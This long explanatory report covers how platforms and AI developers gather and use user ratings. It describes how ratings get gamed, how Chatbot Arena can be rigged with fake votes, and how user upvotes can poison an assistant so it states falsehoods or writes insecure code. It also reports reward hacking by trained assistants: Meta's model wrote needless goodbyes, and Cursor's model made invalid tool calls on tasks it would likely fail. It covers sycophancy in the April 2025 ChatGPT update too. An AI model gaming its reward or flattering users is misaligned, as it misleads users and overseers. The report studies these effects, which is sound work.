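That support is weaker if the company tried 20 wordings and kept the one that agreed best, because some of the agreement then comes from the selection. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform can find an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. Platforms have a motive to do this. Cunningham writes that they attract criticism both for hosting sensitive content and for judging it, and that they prefer to justify their decisions by pointing to user preferences. A company could strengthen its case by publishing the wordings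 it rejected and their results.

Even after choosing a question, a company can limit how much the answers count. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook found in a survey that posts seen by many people were more likely to be considered "bad for the world". Engineers trained a model to predict that answer and demoted the posts it predicted people would consider bad. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often, and an internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

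The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Still, the summary shows that the fall in sessions prompted the team to try a weaker version. A question about returning to the app is less likely to create this conflict, because Meta hopes people will say they plan to return, which the company already wants them to do.

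## How do users, creators and developers game ratings?

Strategic rating means choosing an answer for its effect rather than to report an experience. A passenger rates strategically by giving an ordinary taxi ride five stars to protect the driver's job, and so do fan club members who upvote a video they haven't watched. The motive may be kind, selfish or hostile, but the platform can no longer learn from the rating what the person thought.

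### Why random surveys are harder to game

A group that wants to promote a video can like it at any time, but it can't choose to be asked about the video in a random survey. At Kuaishou's rate of about one question per 200 views, the group would have to watch the video about 4,000 times to be asked about it 20 times.

Low response rates undo part of this protection. Suppose 1,000 ordinary viewers see the question and 20 answer, 12 of them positively. If the survey also reaches 20 people who have agreed always to answer "satisfied", the positive share rises from 60% to 80%.

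| Honest ratings | Positive before | Positive after 20 coordinated votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 620 of 1,020 (60.8%) |

The group makes up only 2 percent of the people asked but supplies half the answers. If all 1,000 ordinary viewers had answered, the same 20 votes would hardly have changed the result.

Inverse propensity weighting can help here, although platforms adopted it for another reason. If each ordinary viewer's answer counts 50 times and each group member's counts once, the video with 20 honest ratings also ends up at 60.8 percent. This requires the platform to know that the group's members always answer. TikTok's model can predict this from how many surveys a person has submitted, but a new account has no such history. Clipping the weights, as Google did, also weakens the protection because the most frequent answerers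 then count more than they should.

A satisfaction model also offers some protection, because it pools answers about similar videos. Twenty false answers about one cooking video should move its predicted rating less than they would move a simple average, though they may slightly distort predictions for other cooking videos.

### Users who steer their own feeds

Much strategic rating is meant to improve the rater's own recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 750 people to test whether listeners change their behaviour to get better recommendations. They built a music player and told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end. They told the other half only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session,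 each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned and then listened again.

People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed almost every behaviour the researchers measured, which suggests that people were acting partly for their own benefit, though they may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

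In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked so that the algorithm wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. These answers are self-reported. The people in the experiment had also just read about the algorithm, so the 1.9 may overstate how much people normally adjust.

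This behaviour makes data harder to reuse. An earlier theoretical paper by three of the same researchers, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), models users who act strategically towards a platform that learns from them. Cen and colleagues explain that what a platform learns under one algorithm may then poorly predict what people would do under another. If users learn that watch time now matters more than likes, those who used to withhold likes may start leaving videos early instead.

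Surveys are open to the same behaviour, since Facebook and YouTube have said publicly that the answers influence what people see. A viewer who enjoyed a gossip video might say it wasn't worth their time so that gossip doesn't fill their feed. That answer is misleading about the video, but it may be a better guide to what the viewer wants next than an honest one.

### Reports and blocks as weapons

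Strategic use of controls does more damage when it affects what other people see. Cunningham and colleagues write that users often report or block content to influence its ranking for others. They cite a 2019 study of Twitter by Burrell, Kahn and others, which found people reporting tweets and accounts, or dismissing posts, to benefit themselves, their account or a cause. Negative signals are an attractive target because they are so rare that a dozen coordinated reports can make a post look like an urgent problem.

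Some platforms limit how much these signals can count. A cap sets a maximum penalty from reports, and normalising can give less weight to reports from someone who reports everything. Platforms have also explored trust scores, which estimate how reliable each user's reports are. A report from a trusted user might lower a post's ranking immediately, while one from an unknown account sends the post to a human reviewer. The scores can also help identify brigaders, people who coordinate to push content up or down. LinkedIn said in 2023 that it used reports to decide which posts its reviewers should see first. A false report then wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't lower the post's ranking by itself.

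Another approach looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Twitter's Birdwatch, later called Community Notes, favoured notes that users on both sides of a dispute rated helpful. Cunningham and colleagues present this as a way to find good content, but it should also make gaming harder, because a campaign by one faction wouldn't be enough. A determined group could still build accounts that appear to belong to the other side. The workshop report gives no figures for how well any of these defences stop coordinated campaigns.

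### Rating inflation

In marketplaces, raters often know that a low score can cost someone money. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes the extreme case of Uber and Lyft, where anything below five stars puts a driver at risk of deactivation. Passengers who know this may give five stars for an ordinary ride, and drivers have an incentive to ask for them. As the average rises, an honest four-star rating does more damage, so even more passengers give five.

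Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. On the freelancing site oDesk, according to *Picky Eaters*, the average rose by a full star over seven years. Sellers might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues developed a way to separate greater satisfaction from inflation, in which buyers give higher ratings without being more satisfied. In the one marketplace for which they had detailed transaction data, they found that inflation accounted for much of the rise.

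Pressure from the person being rated may not be the only reason scores rise. Janssen and Ribar studied more than five million reviews on an online wine platform, where scores also rose strongly even though people were rating wines rather than workers. They compared the scores with the text of the reviews. If people write the same lukewarm comments as before but give higher scores, they have probably changed how they use the scale.

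Marketplaces can make feedback private, so that a low rating doesn't hurt the seller publicly, or change the rating scale. In the labour-market trial of a scale made up mostly of positive phrases, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* found no discernible overall inflation during the test, whereas ratings on a numeric scale that the same platform launched in 2007 had inflated. But scores rose gradually among clients who had submitted at least ten ratings, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. New clients kept the overall average down, but norms might still shift over several years. *Picky Eaters* explores another remedy by identifying restaurant-goers who tend to give low ratings and testing how well their scores predict quality.

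Viewers should face less of this pressure with satisfaction surveys if creators can't see who answered. Creators can still change what they make to suit the ranking, as publishers did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

The best-studied target for fake votes in AI is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to give every model a score, so that:

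chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 17 means winning 52 percent. Gaps near the top of the table are often smaller. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, shows only two points between seventh and tenth place in the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, and a two-point lead means winning 50.3 percent of the time. Arena treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, but headline writers may still report them as leads.

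Arena and the model developers it ranks both have money at stake in these votes. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June. Developers pay Arena for analyses based on users' feedback, and a high rank is good advertising for them.

A voter who wants to help one company has to know which answer came from its model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers, who worked with Arena's developers, then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million votes.

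| Simulated change in rank | Votes the model already had | Fake votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Lower-ranked models were usually easier to move in the rankings because they had fewer votes. The attacker also needed far more prompts than votes, because the site picks models at random and most pairs don't include the target model. Random selection makes manipulation harder here, as it does in a random survey.

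In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that they could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of fake votes. Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the rank of the model being promoted. By using those votes too, they raised a small model 15 places in one simulation, compared with one place after about 27,000 ordinary votes.

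Defenders can make such attacks more expensive, though not impossible. The Google and Berkeley team estimated that an attack on an unprotected site would cost about $440, mostly for preparation. If each account could enter only 100 prompts, the 206,000 prompts in the table would require 2,060 accounts. This limit helps only if accounts are hard to get, so the researchers consider requiring a login linked to an email address, phone number or social media profile the most effective way to raise the cost. Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and further tests to keep out bots.

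A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. In the simulations, this caught careless attackers but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking whenever their own model wasn't involved. Publishing slightly altered scores exposed these attackers too, but made the leaderboard less accurate.

Both teams worked only with simulations and told Arena about the weakness in 2024. Arena said in the January 2025 paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful attack might have gone unnoticed.

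### Testing many models and publishing the best

A developer can also raise its score without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on Arena shortly before it launched Llama 4. Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so a company can test many versions, release the one that does best and leave the other scores unpublished.

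Some of the advantage of entering many models is luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale on the live site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

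LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company still benefits from noise if it publishes only its best score. LMArena had a stronger objection to the claimed size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to suggest gains of up to 100 points, and LMArena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was chosen arbitrarily. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new users voted.

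New votes can correct for luck, but they won't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing the version Arena's voters like best. LMArena regards this selection as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will tune models to Arena instead of improving them generally. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena noted that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly show what human voters would do.

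In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, which cites TechCrunch. A high score can therefore reflect a different version from the one people get, though this case doesn't show how common the practice was.

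Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, suggesting a limit of three. LMArena said it would state explicitly that any developer may test several versions. If a company tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

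That should remove much of the luck, but the rejected versions stay hidden. The software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier reply from Arena for avoiding this point. He argued that unpublished scores encourage companies to game the system and hide useful information about how well they are doing.

In October 2026, Arena announced an alignment ranking that measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, all of which voters may overlook. A model that pleases voters could do badly on this ranking, but it doesn't prevent anyone from rigging the main one.

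### Poisoning an assistant through votes

Fake votes on a leaderboard change a model's reputation, but if a developer trains on users' votes, fake votes can change the model itself for everyone who uses it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with no special access could change a model this way. Such a user can't write the assistant's answers, but they can prompt it until it sometimes states a chosen falsehood, then upvote those answers.

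The researchers simulated the attack on open models with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most tests used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5 percent to between 51 and 65 percent, depending on the version of the attack. With fake financial news, it rose from 34 to about 81 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

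The attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words. With 2,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16 percent of its open-ended answers were false. Insecure code was the exception, as the model left out a standard security check in 60 percent of its programs after training on the original 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new "fact".

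The result also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. The researchers say DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, had comparable effects, but the figures they report for it are much lower, at 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent in open-ended answers.

Adding honest votes did little to protect the model, which still chose the fake news 73 percent of the time when trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. In the survey example, 1,000 honest ratings outweighed 20 false ones because they were all about the same video. Here, the honest ratings were mostly about other subjects, so they provided little evidence against the false claim. An attacker may therefore need only a few votes on a subject that hardly anyone else asks about, even if the assistant has millions of users.

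Hillel and colleagues tested their attack in a simulation, not on a live assistant, and let all the attacker's votes into the training data unfiltered. Commercial developers may have safeguards that the experiments left out. If a developer accepted at most ten votes from each user, 200 votes would require 20 accounts. Developers could also discard votes on prompts that dictate the answer, or check what a model has learned about rarely discussed subjects before releasing it. The researchers called for auditing and stronger safeguards and contacted major developers, but they did not test any defences.

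## How are in-chat ratings used to train an assistant?

Most assistants show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button with each answer. Meta AI users can also press and hold a message to attach an emoji, such as a heart. Some products have users rate the whole session. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Other products occasionally show two answers to the same prompt and have users choose the better one. Google does this in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and records both answers and the choice under its *Feedback* policy.

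A thumb or an emoji rates one answer, so a developer can use it to label that answer. A session score is harder to train on because it may cover fifty answers, and a low score doesn't show which of them went wrong.

### What developers say they do with ratings

OpenAI confirmed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight of each reward affects how the model behaves. It also uses thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices to compare new models with old ones in A/B tests before a launch.

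The big developers' current policies let them train on rated conversations, often even when the user has opted out of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs up or down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a consumer rates a response, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train on it. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may train on those that users rate, so administrators can turn the rating buttons off.

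Gemini users can stop Google from training on their chats by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. But if they then send feedback, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows Google to use that feedback and the last 24 hours of their chats to improve its AI. Human reviewers see this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data and says the labels may include human ratings. Naidu (2025) reported in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta's privacy policy also covers feedback given to its AI.

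These policies show what the companies may do, but most don't disclose how much rated data goes into any model. They also make the data more selective, because people who have opted out contribute only the conversations they chose to rate. Session scores in Claude Code are an exception because Anthropic can't use them to train models, according to its *Data usage* page.

Ratings are also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks and counted thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. The thumbs people give are mostly positive. In data that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) took from Anthropic's assistant Claude, 76 percent of ratings were thumbs up in October 2024 and 73 percent in November. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people who give thumbs are self-selected, so these figures don't show how satisfied Claude's users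 were overall.

### Paid annotators and users

Developers traditionally train reward models on the judgements of paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. An annotator sees the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chooses the more engaging one. Meta selects the conversations and gives annotators guidelines, which it kept largely the same over time. It also removes pairs in which one reply is much longer or has many more emojis than the other, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer length or emojis.

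A user sees one reply and chooses whether to rate it, and the rating can reflect the user's mood as well as the reply's quality. Comparisons avoid this problem. Reward models trained on them usually put the chance that A beats B at σ(score of A − score of B), as in Arena's formula, so only the difference matters. A grateful user who would like any reply raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. A single rating has no second score to cancel this effect. If someone writes "Thank you, you saved my evening" and adds a heart to the reply, the heart may be praise for the reply, thanks for help they got ten minutes earlier, or a way of saying goodbye.

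Users know things that annotators don't, such as whether a recipe worked. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that annotators follow researchers' idea of a good answer, which may differ from what everyday users want. Annotators also disagree with one another. When Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair, their trained reward models matched the unanimous verdicts about 71 percent of the time. The models matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 60 percent of the time, hardly better than an untrained model.

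### Training on single ratings

Developers can train a reward model to predict single ratings. To test how much accuracy this loses compared with training on pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labeled it good or bad according to whether the annotator had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3 percent less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But this test was easier than real use. Each prompt was equally likely to come with a good or a bad label, so the model couldn't learn to predict labels from signs that the user was grateful, regardless of the answer's quality. Every answer also had a label, whereas in real use people leave nearly all answers unrated.

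A developer can also train the assistant on the ratings directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method for this called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Unlike DPO, KTO needs no pairs, only a label of good or bad for each answer. It starts from this quantity:

*r* = log(chance that the model writes the answer / chance that a frozen earlier copy writes it)

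Training raises *r* for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down:

loss for a thumbs-up = *w*₊ · [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))]

loss for a thumbs-down = *w*₋ · [1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))]

The weights *w*₊ and *w*₋ set how much each kind of rating counts. Suppose that β is 0.1, a common choice, *z* is zero and both weights are 1. Before training, *r* is zero and the loss on a thumbs-up is 0.5. If *r* rises to 10, the loss falls to 0.27. For a 100-token answer, *r* reaches 10 when each token becomes about 10 percent more likely.

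The reference point *z* measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy on average. KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. If the model becomes more likely to write cheerful text whatever the prompt, *z* rises along with *r* and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn which answers suit each prompt.

An example also has less influence as *r* moves away from *z*. At *r* = −50, a thumbs-up has about one thirty-eighth of the influence it has at *z*. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection against accidental ratings, since a thumbs-up on an answer the model gives a very low probability may be a mistake. But KTO can also ignore correct ratings that are hard to learn from.

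*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for thumbs ratings because it needs no matched pairs, and says a thumbs-down should push the model harder than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly than gains. But Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results when the good examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With three thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, roughly the ratio in the Claude data, each thumbs-down would count two to three times as much as a thumbs-up, but only to make up for being rarer. They suggest giving the bad examples more weight for tasks such as avoiding toxic answers.

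KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good examples. In another, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72 percent. The KTO model beat the reference answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO, a difference within the margins of error. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the method for code. However, the researchers made the labels in the 2024 experiments by splitting up existing comparisons. The results are encouraging for training on thumbs ratings because they show that a model can learn well without pairs, but the experiments didn't test what happens when users choose whether to rate.

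### Meta's love reactions

Han and colleagues give the most detailed public account of training an assistant on users' reactions. They used heart emoji reactions, which they call love reactions, from Meta AI. About 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages get one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. For new users, they compared the share of first-day messages that received each reaction against whether the person was active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for several other factors, including how many prompts the person had sent.

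| Ten-point rise in the share of first-day messages with | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| A heart | +8% |
| A thumbs-up | +5% |
| A thumbs-down | −7% |

If 40 percent of users normally return, an 8 percent rise in the odds would bring that to about 42 percent. But ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, so the comparison depends on a few very enthusiastic users. People who like the product may both give hearts and come back, in which case getting other users to give more hearts wouldn't make them return.

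The team then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Only about 1,000 in a random million messages would have one, so a model could be right 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting "no heart". The researchers therefore used a million training examples in which 10 percent of the messages had hearts. This inflates the predicted probabilities, but that matters little to a developer who only wants to know which answer scores higher. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt, the answer and the label.

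On later conversations, the model had an AUC of 0.85, so 85 percent of the time it scored a message with a heart above one without a heart. That's easier than choosing between two answers to the same prompt, because the conversations contain clues, such as a user saying thank you. The researchers found that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

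### Counting silence as a negative

Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even though some had pleased users who never react to messages or didn't know they could.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, examine this assumption for signals such as copying an answer. In their model, a developer sees a positive signal only if the user liked the answer and was also willing to react. That willingness varies with the kind of answer, since people often copy a useful fact but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. Hearts could easily have the opposite pattern, as in this example with invented numbers:

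| | Friendly farewell | Correct recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those users who add a heart | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Answers that get a heart | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Users who liked it, among those who gave no heart | 59.9% | 80.0% |

More people like the recipe, but a reward model trained on hearts would score the farewell almost four times as high. The last row shows that a missing reaction means little when reactions are this rare. If a developer believed that 80 percent of users liked the recipe, seeing that one user didn't react shouldn't change that belief, yet the training data record that user as a negative.

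Wang and colleagues propose training one model to estimate whether users like an answer and another to estimate whether they would react. An answer without a reaction then counts partly as a positive and partly as a negative. They prove that this removes the bias if both estimates are right, but that is hard to ensure because a developer can learn only the product of the two from the logs. A 60 percent chance of liking an answer and a 0.5 percent chance of reacting give the same product as 30 percent and 1 percent. To separate them, the developer needs further assumptions or other data, such as a random survey. The researchers tested their method on public data with known preferences and simulated reactions, so it's unclear how well it would work on real users.

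Meta's choice to count silence as a negative is correct if the aim is only to predict hearts. Han and colleagues say that hearts are a proxy and that they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. A higher predicted rate of hearts doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

The reward model predicted hearts very well. The researchers had it score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the assistant, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on live users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful for spotting a version that will get fewer hearts. However, none of the ten had been trained to get hearts, and a score that predicts hearts for ordinary models can stop predicting them once a model is trained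 to raise that score.

### The live test

The researchers trained three versions of the assistant from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In training, the assistant wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so answers to the prompts for hearts were not scored for helpfulness.

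Meta then compared the three versions in an A/B test, in which each answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
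| Wrongly refused requests in offline tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is large in relative terms, but it amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. More than 998,000 of those prompts still got no heart, and the test can't show whether the users who sent them were more or less happy than before.

The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Meta calculated that range as if every prompt came from a different person, but some people give many hearts, so the true range is probably wider and may include zero. The increase for the aggressive version is much more certain, at 187 to 374 extra hearts.

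If hearts caused people to return, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02 percent, based on the retention analysis. Han and colleagues don't report whether retention changed in the test.

Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. On the usual scale for reward models trained on comparisons, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52 percent of the time, which is a small loss, and to the aggressive version's about 56 percent of the time, which is noticeable. Both preference rates are a reward model's estimates, not new human judgements.

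The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while the length of answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may be just what people want, though it is less useful to someone asking about a tax form.

Training on hearts also worked against proper refusals. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, and they relied on the safety reward to counteract the effect. Violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

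### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The share of messages containing "bye" nearly quadrupled in the aggressive version. It said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more. One of the versions trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both of these versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The cause was in the training data. People often give a heart at the end of a good conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The heart was probably meant for the whole conversation, but it was recorded as a label on the last message. The reward model therefore learned to predict hearts for farewells, and the assistant learned to write farewells. Follow-up questions have the opposite problem because they usually come mid-conversation, before the user has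 a reason to give a heart.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the extra hearts. The aggressive version wrote about 20,800 more messages with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each were still twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Abrupt goodbyes presumably get fewer. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone, so the assistant learned an annoying habit that barely raised its ratings.

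Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems too lenient, since the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. Users who needed a follow-up question to get a useful answer would have been worse served. The researchers suggest that future work reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

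### Giving ratings a smaller role

Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious with their social chatbots. They trained models to predict five signals: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write a comment. They concluded that these models were "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning, which trains an assistant to produce responses that earn a higher reward.

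Some of their reasons resemble the problems with hearts. Users gave a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the model learned to prefer long answers over asking questions. Users also tended to leave thumbs ratings at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.

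The team kept only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and used these as extra scores when choosing which sample answers to train on. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, but this didn't prevent over-optimisation either. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Using annotators avoids the bias that arises when users choose whether to rate, but a model can still learn to exploit annotators' judgements.

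In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how users respond to its work, producing a new version as often as every five hours. The rewards come mainly from users' behaviour, such as what they do with the model's edits, so they aren't strictly in-chat ratings. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

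Cursor also had to decide how to treat examples that had no clear label. At first it discarded those in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. In a separate case, the model learned to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Meta's assistant had the opposite problem and asked too few questions, because an answer without a heart counted as a failure.

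## Do users' ratings favour agreeable answers over good ones?

People give higher ratings to an assistant that takes their side than to one that disagrees with them, even when the disagreement might have helped them more. But making an already agreeable assistant more flattering seems to raise its ratings only a little. Both tendencies may have contributed to the best-known failure involving in-chat ratings, in which OpenAI launched a new version of ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

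### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, by testing many small changes separately and combining the promising ones. The update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combined model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

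OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, was longer and more cautious. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs ratings, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in its second explanation. OpenAI reported no test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

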